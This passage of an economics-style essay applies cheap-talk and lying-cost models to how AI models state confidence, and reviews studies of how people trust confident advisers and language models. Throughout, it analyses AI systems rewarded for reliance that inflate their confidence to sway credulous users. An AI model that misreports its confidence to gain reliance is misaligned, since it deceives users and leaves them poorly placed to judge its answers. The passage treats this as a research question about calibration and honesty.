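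The user's doubt about whether the sender is informed can leave her better off, depending on what an uninformed sender wants. Suppose *b* = 0.20, there are two possible statements, and one sender in ten is uninformed. If every sender were informed, the boundary between the statements would be at 10% and the user would avoid 27% of her loss. An uninformed sender that wants low reliance always says "doubtful". The user then reduces her reliance less when she hears that word, so informed senders become more willing to use it and the boundary moves to 23%. She avoids 35% of her loss, even though a tenth of the statements she hears carry no information. When *b* is only 0.12, informed senders are already fairly frank, and adding uninformed senders of this kind makes her slightly worse off.

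If the uninformed sender wants high reliance, it always says "likely", which makes the vaguest statement even less informative. With *b* = 0.20, the user then avoids only 23% of her loss, and Srivastava and colleagues prove that this kind of sender always makes the receiver worse off. An AI rewarded for being relied on would resemble this kind, and small models that report near-maximum confidence regardless of the question behave the same way. A model that said "I don't know" when it had no information would be closer to the helpful kind.

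The receiver may also be unsure which way an uninformed sender leans. If both directions are equally likely and such senders are rare, she can again be better off, and some communication is possible when *b* is between 0.25 and 0.5, where the standard model allows none.

The uninformed sender in the model knows that it is ignorant and chooses its statement accordingly, whereas a language model may have no internal sign that it is guessing. The effect on the user is similar as long as the language model's statement would be the same whatever the truth is.

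### People tell more truth than the model predicts

In the laboratory, people share more than Sobel and Crawford's model allows. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, showed one student, the sender, a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender sent a message to another student, the receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by choosing the true number, while senders earned most when the choice was higher than the true number by a known amount. No two students were paired twice. The table shows how strongly messages and choices correlated with the true number, beside the predictions of the most informative equilibrium.

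| Sender wants choice higher by | Truth and message: predicted / actual | Truth and choice: predicted / actual | Receiver's average points: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

Messages became less informative as interests diverged, which was the central prediction. But even with the largest conflict, where theory predicts that messages carry no information, they still carried some. When senders said "5", 44% of the time the true number was 1, and the average was 3.25.

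Receivers gained little from the extra truth. When the conflict of interest was largest, they would have earned 71.6 points by ignoring every message and choosing 5. They earned 65.8, because many trusted the messages too much or corrected them badly. Senders earned more than predicted. There was no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds. So an informative statement can still leave the people who hear it worse off than if they had heard nothing.

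Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested whether a preference for honesty explains the extra truth-telling. They had subjects decide in teams of two and recorded the advice that teammates gave each other. Most truthful messages were the sender's best move given what the sender expected the receiver to do, but those expectations differed from the ones equilibrium requires. Subjects' truthfulness in a separate task, where they reported to the experimenter and had no opponent, was a poor predictor of their behavior in the game. Lafky and colleagues also found no sign that concern for the other player's earnings made a difference.

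This gives a reason to doubt that the extra truthfulness carries over to trained models. If people are frank mainly because they misjudge their listeners, enough feedback could remove the frankness, and training supplies far more feedback than 31 rounds. Training could do this without correct beliefs about users, as long as it rewards the statements that users act on. Frankness can decline even among people. In Minozzi and Woon's (2016) *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private motives addressed the same receiver and exaggerated more and more over time. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which senders trained on this game by reinforcement learning tended to become less informative as *b* grew.

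But developers also train models on human writing and reward honesty directly, which could make the models franker than the theory predicts. The language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested did reveal more than the theory's equilibria allow, but nobody had trained them on the game's payoffs.

### How large *b* is for a commercial assistant

This argument depends on the value of *b*, which the theory doesn't supply. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say commercial assistants may be optimised for goals that go along with users' welfare but aren't identical to it. That is compatible with a *b* of 0.01, which would allow seven distinguishable levels of confidence, and with a *b* of 0.25, which would allow none.

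The case for a small *b* starts with how much a customer is worth to the developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer earns one cent each time a customer relies on an answer and expects another $100 from her in the future if she stays. In the running example, the AI stays honest if a wrong answer costs its side at least 1.67 times what it earns when she relies on an answer. With these figures, it is enough for one wrong answer in 6,000 to drive a customer away. If one in 3,000 did, the developer would want her to rely on an answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right, which is also when she should rely on it.

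*b* could be large, because customers may leave much more rarely than that. Before leaving over an error, a user has to discover it, blame the AI for it, and believe that a competitor would have done better. Users find out within minutes that a computer program fails, but they may not find out for decades that advice about a pension was poor. The developer earns income from the user's reliance immediately, while the user bears most of the harm from a mistake. If the assistant also earns a commission on what it recommends, the developer's and user's interests diverge more for those answers.

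Errors can also be too costly for the developer. If more than one user left per 1,000 wrong answers, the developer would lose from reliance even on the easy questions, and *b* would be negative. A fear of lawsuits could have the same effect. The pattern in the model then reverses, so that cautious statements are vague and confident ones are precise. For example, a patient learns very little about a particular answer from a warning that the AI attaches to almost every medical answer.

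*b* probably has many values, and any reading I gave of these arguments would be a guess about only one. It is likely to be small where users notice errors quickly and large where they don't, so the same phrase from the same assistant could deserve more trust in programming than in financial planning, or less. Training may also have given the model a different *b* from its developer's, and users can't observe either. The coarse phrases in the table are credible to someone who knows *b*, but Srivastava and colleagues find that when a sender's bias could be either small or large, the chance that it is large may stop communication altogether.

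## The case that it is inflated but can still be read

The two cases so far assume that every user knows what the AI wants and corrects for it. If so, the AI misleads nobody on average and has no reason to exaggerate, since any way of stating confidence works equally well once users know how to interpret it. Yet people with something to sell exaggerate, always in the same direction, and some listeners believe them. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) gives the example of stock analysts, whose overoptimistic recommendations deceive some investors.

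Their explanation is that some listeners are credulous. A credulous user takes the stated confidence at face value, so if the AI exaggerates too much, she may rely on an answer more than is best for the AI's goals. That risk limits how much the AI exaggerates, so other users can subtract the exaggeration.

### Deriving the overstatement

As before, an answer has a chance *x* of being right, the user wants her reliance to equal *x*, and the AI wants it to equal *x* + *b*. A share *q* of users are credulous, meaning their reliance equals whatever number the AI states. Suppose for now that the confidence scale has no upper limit, and that the AI speaks to many users at once and cares about their average reliance.

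If the AI always overstates by the same amount *d*, it states *x* + *d*. Sophisticated users know this, subtract *d*, and rely on the answer to degree *x*. Credulous users rely on it to degree *x* + *d*. Average reliance is

(1 − *q*)*x* + *q*(*x* + *d*) = *x* + *qd*.

The AI wants this to be *x* + *b*, so *qd* must equal *b*, and the overstatement is

*d* = *b*/*q*.

Average reliance on every answer then exactly matches the AI's objective, so no other statement could serve that objective better. Sophisticated users learn the exact truth, so they have no reason to change their behavior either.

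The overstatement is the same if the AI speaks to one user and doesn't know which kind she is. Suppose it considers stating *e* more than *x* + *b*/*q*. A sophisticated user would rely on the answer to degree *x* + *e*, which misses the AI's ideal by *e* − *b*. A credulous user would miss it by *b*/*q* + *e* − *b*. The AI's expected loss is

(1 − *q*)(*e* − *b*)² + *q*(*b*/*q* + *e* − *b*)² = *e*² + *b*²(1/*q* − 1),

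which is smallest when *e* is zero. Kartik and colleagues derive both versions, and Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, use the second.

The table shows an answer with a 60% chance of being right when *b* is 0.05, so that the AI wants 65% reliance.

| | Half of users credulous | A quarter credulous |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement, *b*/*q* | 10 points | 20 points |
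| The AI states | 70% | 80% |
| Sophisticated users rely | 60% | 60% |
| Credulous users rely | 70% | 80% |
| Average reliance | 65% | 65% |

Inflation rises as credulous users become rarer because sophisticated users undo whatever the AI adds. The whole push towards 65% has to come from credulous users, so the fewer there are, the further the AI has to push each one. The logic is similar with a single user. The AI would like a sophisticated user to rely on the answer five points more, which tempts it to raise its statement. The chance that she is credulous and already relying too much restrains it. If that chance is small, a credulous user's reliance has to be far too high before the restraint offsets the temptation.

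Halving the share of credulous users therefore doubles each one's error. Losses grow with the square of the error, so each credulous user's loss quadruples and their combined loss doubles. Kartik and colleagues allow for partly naive listeners, who discount what they hear but do so incorrectly. Such a rule of thumb doesn't protect credulous users, because if they all subtracted five points from every statement, the AI would add five more.

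### Where the scale ends

Confidence stops at 100%. An AI that adds 20 points can't add them to 90%, and Ottaviani and Squintani show that the exact correspondence between truth and statement then breaks down at the top. They assume, as in the last section, that all values of *x* are equally likely. For *b* = 0.05, their formula gives these patterns:

- If half of users are credulous, the AI adds ten points to every chance up to 88%. Above that it says "100%", which sophisticated users read as 94%.
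- If a quarter are credulous, it adds twenty points up to 80%. Above that it says "100%", which sophisticated users read as 90%.

Expressing confidence as odds, which have no upper limit, would not remove the ceiling, because the credulous user can't rely on an answer more than completely. Ottaviani and Squintani note that full revelation would return if naive listeners took even impossible claims literally, which here would mean treating "110%" as more than certain.

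If fewer than a quarter of users are credulous, the top range splits into several groups, each with its own statement very close to 100%, so "99%" and "99.9%" might mean quite different things. If credulous users are rarer still, the inflation no longer fits on the scale. With one in twenty credulous, for example, the AI would have to add 100 points to every figure. The coarse ranges of Crawford and Sobel's model remain possible when credulous users are rare, although Ottaviani and Squintani find the beliefs that support those ranges somewhat implausible.

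Even with the bunching at the top, sophisticated users learn far more than they would if everyone were sophisticated. In that case, a *b* of 0.05 would allow only three distinguishable statements. The table gives the share of the loss from always choosing 50% that a user avoids by listening.

| Credulous users | Sophisticated user | Credulous user | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | – | 81% |
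| A quarter | 99% | 58% | 89% |
| Half | 99.8% | 89% | 94% |
| All | – | 97% | 97% |

In this model, a campaign to teach people about inflated confidence would help those it reached, hurt everyone else, and leave the average user worse off. If everyone is credulous, the AI adds only its five points, and a five-point error harms a user less than having only three vague statements to go on. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the sender's bias is a better policy than educating the audience.

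However, the AI may have no incentive to reduce that bias. If all users are sophisticated, their distrust hurts the AI, so it would gain from a smaller conflict of interest. But if only some users are sophisticated and the scale is unbounded, the AI gets exactly its preferred average level of reliance. Kartik and colleagues use this result to explain why a regulator might have to force financial firms to separate research from investment banking. Under the standard theory, firms would do so voluntarily.

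### If the AI wants only reliance

All of this depends on the AI wanting only a limited amount of extra reliance. The sceptic's AI always wants credulous users to rely on it more, so it has no reason to limit its exaggeration. It still says "90%" every time. In the running example, a credulous user then loses half a point per question, and a sophisticated user learns no more than she would if there were no credulous users. So credulity makes statements readable only where the AI's interests already overlap somewhat with the user's.

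### Costs of departing from the truth

Exaggeration can also be limited by a direct cost to the sender. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists audits that punish false reports, the effort of falsifying figures, and a plain aversion to lying. The nearest equivalent for a language model might be training that penalises a statement for differing from the model's own estimate. (A miscalibration penalty is different, since it depends on how often the answers turn out to be right.)

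Suppose that all users are sophisticated, *b* is 0.05, and the AI's penalty for a misstatement is half its penalty for an equally large error in the user's reliance. In Kartik's solution, the AI then tells the truth about an answer that is certainly wrong. It overstates a 10% chance of being right by about eight points, and chances from 30% to 88% by nearly ten. Above 88%, it says "100%". The pattern is almost the same as with half of users credulous, and Kartik shows that a credulous listener is in effect one kind of lying cost.

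He also proves that some bunching remains however large the lying cost is, as long as higher chances never lead to lower claims. Each sender must claim a little more than the one below it to set itself apart, so senders reach the highest available claim before their chances reach the maximum. A larger cost shrinks the bunch, and as the cost approaches zero, the bunch grows until nearly every sender makes the highest claim.

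Lying costs can keep a statement informative when cheap talk would convey nothing. In Crawford and Sobel's model, statements carry no information once the sender's bias, *b*, reaches 0.25. Adding a lying cost with weight *k* raises that threshold to 0.25 + *k*, which is 0.75 in the example where *k* is 0.5.

The AI in this model is penalized for exaggerating, even though its exaggerations mislead no one. It keeps exaggerating because users expect the inflation and would subtract ten points even from an honest "60%". If a developer trained an AI to be strictly honest, users would discount its stated confidence in the same way until they learned that this AI was different.

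Bunching at the top appears in both people and language models. When interests diverged most in Cai and Wang's laboratory game, senders chose the highest message 57% of the time, which Ottaviani and Squintani cite in support of their model. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100 on a 100-point scale for almost all its answers. Its average rating was about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its ratings more. Across models from six laboratories, 120 of 167 wrong answers in the condition with buried evidence had a stated confidence above 80, and only 15 had one below 50.

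*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports an even more extreme case, in which AI agents estimated whether they would succeed at a task. Nearly all of a Gemini model's estimates were 100%, but when its estimate was near 100%, it succeeded only about 20% of the time. It succeeded on 22% of tasks overall, so a reader could learn almost nothing from an estimate of 100% beyond that average.

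These bunches are much larger than the theory predicts for a small *b*. With half of users credulous and a *b* of 0.05, only answers with more than an 88% chance of being right should get the highest stated confidence. A large *b* or a very small lying cost would produce a bigger bunch, but so would a model that is bad at reporting what it knows. Bunching is therefore weak evidence about incentives. It does show that subtracting the inflation would recover little information from some models, because nearly all their confidence statements are the same.

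### Reports tied to a private score

To impose a lying cost, a developer would need something to compare the stated confidence with. The true chance that an answer is right isn't observable, so the developer would have to use a proxy, such as a confidence score computed from the model's internals. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies a sender who knows the truth, also sees a private "anchor", such as an internal score, and incurs a lying cost for reporting something different from the anchor. The receiver sees only the report.

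In this model, a stricter rule makes the report less informative. If departures from the score are penalized very heavily, the sender repeats its score, errors included. If the penalty is light, it moves the report away from the score and towards what it knows, to influence the receiver. Bertomeu's formulas for normally distributed quantities show the size of the effect. Suppose the typical error in the score is half the typical spread of the truth. A report that repeats the score then conveys 80% of the variation in the truth. The report conveys 89% if a departure is penalized twice as heavily as an equal miss in the receiver's action, and 99.8% if it is penalized a tenth as heavily.

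When the cost is exactly zero, the anchor no longer matters and the model becomes ordinary cheap talk. But Bertomeu proves that communication can approach full revelation as the cost shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that receivers keep interpreting reports almost as they would if the anchor contained no noise.

The burden falls on the sender, whose average overstatement in the same example grows from 0.4 times the bias to almost ten times as the penalty for departures shrinks. Reports inflated that much need a long scale, and if the scale has fixed ends, some still pile up at them. A confidence percentage leaves little room for inflation, so near-perfect revelation seems unachievable with it. The warning about strict rules applies better to AI, because a model trained to repeat a noisy score passes the noise on to its users.

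Bertomeu also compares numbers with words. When the conflict of interest is small enough, both sides do best with costless labels alone, such as an analyst's "buy" or "hold". Labels can then make very fine distinctions, and adding an anchored number disturbs the boundaries between them more than it refines their meaning. When the conflict is moderate, a label and a number together can work better than either alone. A user might then learn most from an AI that says "fairly sure, 80%", and she would read the 80% differently after "fairly sure" than after "very sure".

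### Competition can change what the numbers mean

Inflation can also come from rivalry between senders. Casella, Kartik and colleagues tested this with a bargaining game in *Communication in context*. A sender offers to share $10 with a receiver by sending the message "If you decide to play with me, I will give you *x* dollars". If the receiver declines, each player gets $2. If he accepts, the sender divides the $10 as she likes, regardless of what she promised. In a second version, two senders make offers and the receiver chooses one or declines both.

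The experimenters ran the game with 189 students in a New York laboratory, who played eight rounds without feedback, and with 994 people online, who played once.

| | Mean offer, one sender | Mean offer, two senders |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, first round | $4.80 | $5.60 |
| Laboratory, all rounds | $4.90 | $5.90 |
| Online, scaled to $10 | $4.75 | $5.15 |

Competition raised the offers but made no significant difference to what senders actually gave, what receivers expected, or how often receivers agreed to play. Receivers neither took the higher offers literally nor became more suspicious. Competition did change what a $6 offer meant. A $6 offer from a lone sender was rare and a bad sign, and more than half of such offers left the receiver with nothing. With two senders, fewer than 20% of $6 offers did, and the average payment after a $6 offer was about the same as after a $5 offer. Casella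 and colleagues summarise this as "6 is the new 5". An offer of $7 from a competing sender was as bad a sign as $6 from a lone one.

The online result was weaker. Average payments and expectations fitted the slogan, but people offered $6 by a competing sender most often expected exactly $6. Casella and colleagues suggest that people notice a change of context less in a quick online survey. That setting is probably closer to how most people use an AI.

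The experiment is only an analogy, because a promise about one's own conduct differs from an estimate of whether an answer is right. But it shows that people can adjust to an inflated scale without feedback when both sides can see why it is inflated. If AI companies competed for users by sounding surer, "90%" could come to mean what "80%" had meant, with little harm to people who knew about the competition. However, the adjustment in the experiment was only about a dollar, and everyone knew how many senders there were, whereas users of an AI rarely know what its developer rewarded.

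### Whether users could learn the discount

Users who can't work out the right discount from the AI's incentives might learn it from experience. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answers to a visual task, each with a confidence level, and asked whether each answer was correct. The images didn't help, so participants had to learn what the confidence meant. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten of fifty. They did about as well with an underconfident AI. When higher confidence meant lower accuracy, 44% of participants never learned the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other conditions.

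People can learn to discount an AI's inflated confidence, at least under favourable conditions. Participants in Li and Steyvers's study found out immediately whether each answer was right, and the AI expressed confidence in the same way throughout. Its confidence also separated right from wrong answers so well that someone making perfect use of it would have judged 97% of them correctly. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback comes late or not at all.

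The gap between stated confidence and accuracy is less steady in commercial models. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether portraits were real and how confident they were in their answers. Among the 14 models tested in June 2026, stated confidence ranged from about 7 points below accuracy to 29 points above it. For the best of the models released about four weeks later, the gap was close to zero. A user who had learned to subtract 20 points from an older model's stated confidence, and kept doing so after switching to one of these, would have trusted the new model far too little.

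She also can't assume that newer models need a smaller discount. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's most recent models in their test, had the worst Brier score, 0.367, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103. A model's settings matter too. Within the GPT-5 family, low reasoning effort gave 0.141 and standard effort 0.117. On some questions, she would even need to raise the stated confidence instead of discounting it. When questions were designed to be unknowable, strong models stated 25% confidence, the chance of a blind guess being right, but they were right much more often than that. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that updates to a proprietary model may change both its accuracy and its calibration, and limits its conclusions to the versions it tested.

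A model may change before its users learn how accurate it is when it states a given confidence. If a model always says "98%" and is right 82% of the time, a user would have to check about 230 answers to estimate that accuracy to within five percentage points either way. Few people check that many before the next version arrives, and they would have to check a separate set for each kind of question.

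In theory, the right discount also depends on who the AI takes its audience to be. Kartik and colleagues point out that a sender can have reason to inflate even if no listener is credulous, as long as it believes that some might be. For a trained model, the audience that matters may be the people who rated its answers in training. If they took confident statements at face value, the model could inflate as if its users did the same, and studying users would not reveal the right discount. A new group of raters could also change the discount without users being told.

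A user who doesn't know whether the current version inflates its confidence can still learn something when it reports low confidence. Kartik and colleagues describe a model by Morgan and Stocken in which the sender may or may not be biased upwards and the listener can't tell. When the possible bias is small, an unbiased sender can reveal bad news exactly, because a biased one would not want to imitate it. The sender can convey good news only in broad ranges, since it might have come from either type. So after an update, a user could still take a "30%" seriously, but would need to know more about the new version before relying on a "95%".

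## Whether users discount confident statements

In the last section's model, the share of credulous users determines how far an AI inflates its confidence and who is hurt by it. We can't derive that share from theory, but psychologists have proposed two hypotheses about how people treat confident advisers. Price and Stone proposed the confidence heuristic in 2004, which is that people assume a more confident adviser is more accurate, even when the adviser's record suggests otherwise. A few years later, Tenney and colleagues proposed the calibration hypothesis, which is that people trust advisers whose confidence matches their accuracy and punish those who turn out to be sure and wrong. When Tenney's team gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony, an error damaged a confident witness's credibility more than a hesitant one's.

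Both hypotheses predict that people will believe a confident adviser at first, since Tenney and colleagues think people presume good calibration until they have evidence against it. Once people discover an error, an AI that inflates its confidence will lose credibility if the calibration hypothesis is right, but will lose little if people keep using the heuristic.

### Confident advisers with and without feedback

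Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested both hypotheses with real rewards for accuracy. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten people from photographs of their heads and shoulders. After each guess, participants read an estimate from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and could then revise their own. For the first five photographs, the adviser stated a confidence of either about 95% or about 30%, and was either always right or always wrong by two to four ten-pound steps. Participants learned the true weight after each one. For the last five, the adviser stated no confidence and participants got no feedback.

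Participants then rated their adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. As the calibration hypothesis predicts, they rated sure advisers higher than unsure ones when the adviser had been right (4.00 against 3.67) and lower when the adviser had been wrong (2.23 against 2.84).

Sah and colleagues measured how far participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate. They moved 84% of the way for accurate advisers and 54% for inaccurate ones, but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference in either case. People thought less of an adviser who had been sure and wrong, but there was no clear sign that they followed that adviser's estimates any less than those of an adviser who had been unsure and wrong. For an AI that gains from reliance, whether people follow its estimates matters more than what they think of it.

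The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. Some participants learned for free how accurate their adviser was, some learned nothing, and some could pay to find out.

| Feedback on the adviser | Movement towards a confident adviser | Movement towards an unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free, first study | 67% | 71% |
| Free, second study | 72% | 63% |
| At a price | 77% | 54% |
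| None | 93% | 60% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Without feedback, confident advisers moved estimates much further than unsure ones, and inaccurate advisers had as much influence as accurate ones. Each hypothesis therefore seems to be right under different conditions, since people use accuracy when they can see it easily and rely on confidence when they can't.

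Even the free feedback was unusually clear, because the inaccurate advisers were wrong all five times. Overconfidence is much harder to detect in a language model that always states 98% confidence and is right 82% of the time. A user who checked five of its answers would find no errors 37% of the time.

### Confidence also discourages checking

Participants who had to pay for feedback could buy it before each photograph for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets per photograph. Only 35% of those with a confident adviser bought any feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. On average, participants bought feedback 0.63 times out of five with a confident adviser and 1.58 times with an unsure one. They bought it no more often when the adviser was inaccurate than when the adviser was accurate.

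Among people who never paid to check the advice, confident advisers moved estimates 83% of the way to their own, and unsure advisers moved them 42%. Among people who did pay, the adviser's confidence made no difference. Comparing these two groups is less reliable, because people who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with. This doesn't affect the difference in checking between confident and unsure advisers, since the experimenters assigned advisers at random.

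In this study, people checked unsure advisers 2.5 times as often as confident ones, which weakens the main restraint on inflated confidence. Under the calibration hypothesis, advisers lose credibility when listeners discover their confident errors, but confidence also makes discovery less likely. A discovered error would have to reduce a confident adviser's credibility 2.5 times as much as an unsure adviser's for the expected loss to be equal. In the first study, being wrong rather than right lowered credibility by 1.77 points for confident advisers and 0.83 for unsure ones, a ratio of about 2.1. The two studies are too different for a precise comparison, but they suggest that the heavier punishment and the lower risk of discovery may roughly cancel out.

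Users are right to check confident advice less often if the AI reports its confidence honestly, because an answer with a 95% chance of being right is less worth checking than one with a 30% chance. But if the AI overstates its confidence mainly on hard questions, users who do this will skip the checks they need most.

### How people read language models

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' internal confidence with people's belief in their answers. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, but no confidence number, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, but the results about readers depend less on which model was used.

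The models' ordinary explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed different people the same answers with explanations that said "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People believed the answers more when the wording was more confident. They also believed them more when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them spot errors. In the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So people can make good use of confidence statements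 that reflect the model's internal confidence, but they respond the same way to wording that is unrelated to accuracy.

Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they did slightly worse than the model. A warning is useful only to someone who has an alternative, such as looking the answer up or postponing the decision.

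In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants a hard geography question and the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose between relying on the AI and looking the answer up. They relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. On a separate test, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

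Whether this is too much reliance depends on the model and the stakes. The user in the running example, who should rely on any answer with more than a 70% chance of being right, should rely on all of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers and none of the small Llama's. But she can't tell from the wording which model she is using. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely even more on plain answers that express no confidence, so a model's answers can seem confident and increase reliance without any confidence statement.

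Researchers did find one kind of discounting. Models, like human speakers, hedge more in Japanese than in English, and bilingual people took hedges less seriously in Japanese than in English. Readers seem to adjust for how people normally speak a language, which they know from long experience. That is easier than adjusting for the habits of a particular model.

An AI's confidence can also affect how sure users are of their own decisions. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants were about a quarter of a point more confident on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low.

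### When the doubts are in the wrong places

If people simply follow an AI's expressions of doubt, it can mislead them by expressing doubt about correct answers as well as by sounding too sure of wrong ones. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. A person described a piece, and an AI that could see all the pieces chose one and reported its move. The 210 participants read the exchange and decided whether to accept the move or step in, for example by undoing it or asking the AI to explain. The AI had chosen the right piece 36% of the time.

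The table compares four versions of the AI's message, all about the same moves. The last column combines the two acceptance rates, counting a response as correct if the user accepts a right move or questions a wrong one.

| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
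| Description, plus doubt on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, plus doubt where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |

With the original messages, people accepted wrong moves as readily as right ones. Doubts helped a great deal when someone who knew which moves were wrong placed them. But the AI's own uncertainty predicted its errors poorly on these moves. People did slightly worse with doubts based on it than with the description alone, because they rejected more of the right moves along with the wrong ones.

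Participants gave the AI's doubts some weight whether or not those doubts were informative. The precise description helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for. Users depend less on an AI's confidence when it can give them something to check.

### Experience helps when errors are visible

An AI that is consistently wrong can keep its influence if nobody tells users about its errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model that argued for an answer the experimenters had assigned. Some models argued for the right answer in each of the first four discussions, and others argued for the wrong one.

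When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, models that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for models that had been wrong. Without this feedback, models that had been right were no more persuasive than models that had been wrong (38% against 48%). Trust started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. The experiments varied accuracy rather than stated confidence, but they show that a conversation of several minutes isn't enough for people to identify an unreliable adviser. In the one experiment that compared language models with human advisers, people trusted the models more (83% against 65%).

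Li and Steyvers found that participants given immediate feedback learned to discount an overconfident AI, and they also estimated what participants believed at the start. On average, new participants expected an AI that stated 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time. At average parameter values, their model implies that a newcomer would expect an AI that stated 90% to be right about 89% of the time. The typical newcomer therefore takes high confidence almost at face value but expects more accuracy than the AI states when its confidence is middling, although people varied widely.

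Poelitz and colleagues describe a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its predictions, but the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect than stated confidence on whether they accepted those predictions.

The way an AI product presents answers could supply this experience. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI's stated uncertainty as a signal in a repeated game, in which the user decides each time whether to accept an answer or verify it. Doula and colleagues want users to get into the habit of accepting when uncertainty is low and verifying when it is high. In a pilot with 180 participants, they gave users feedback on every item and a score that depended on their decisions. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, users verified more often, and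 blind acceptance of wrong advice fell by roughly half.

The intervention combined feedback with a score, so its overall effect doesn't show how much each contributed. Feedback on every item is also hard to provide in ordinary use, because the product would need to know the right answer. The AI's way of signalling also stayed fixed throughout. Arghal and colleagues instead study an AI that chooses its reports to win reliance, and find that much of the resulting loss remains no matter how sophisticated the user is.

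### Users who rely too little

Some people trust AI advice too little. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to identify art periods, cities, sarcasm and income levels, then showed them advice and let them revise their answers. Participants knew the advice was right about 80% of the time, yet they changed their response in only about half of all cases. They were right 64% to 73% of the time before the advice and 74% to 77% after it, so they would have done better by copying it.

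Vodrahalli and colleagues then fitted a model of how people used the advice and found that overstating confidence would lead to the best final decisions, because people tended to ignore advice that didn't sound sure. In a new experiment with British participants, those who saw the inflated confidence were right 5.2 percentage points more often than those who saw the original, roughly calibrated figures. The gain was 8.5 points for art and 1.7 for cities.

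Inflated confidence can therefore help the people who hear it, and it doesn't prove that the sender has a selfish motive. An adviser that wanted only to help these participants would also have inflated its confidence. But the advice was better than the participants' own judgement, and greater reliance is most likely to help in that situation. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulations, the gain shrank from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 when it was 75% accurate. The "AI" was an average of earlier participants' answers, and inflating its confidence kept those answers in the same order from least to most confident. Participants also got no feedback on individual questions, so they had no chance to notice the inflation and start discounting it. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use.

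Whether people rely too little on AI may depend on how they rate their own competence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which participants who overrated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. An AI that inflates its stated confidence by the same amount for everyone can't suit both these people and those who accept all its advice.

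*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proposes an honest alternative in which the AI reports which of a few ranges its probability falls in, with boundaries chosen to offset users' biases. The user in the running example could hear only "above 70%" or "below 70%", which is all she needs to decide. This would help if she misreads exact probabilities, but not if the AI has a motive to mislead her. An AI that gains whenever she relies on it would always say "above 70%".

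### How many users are credulous

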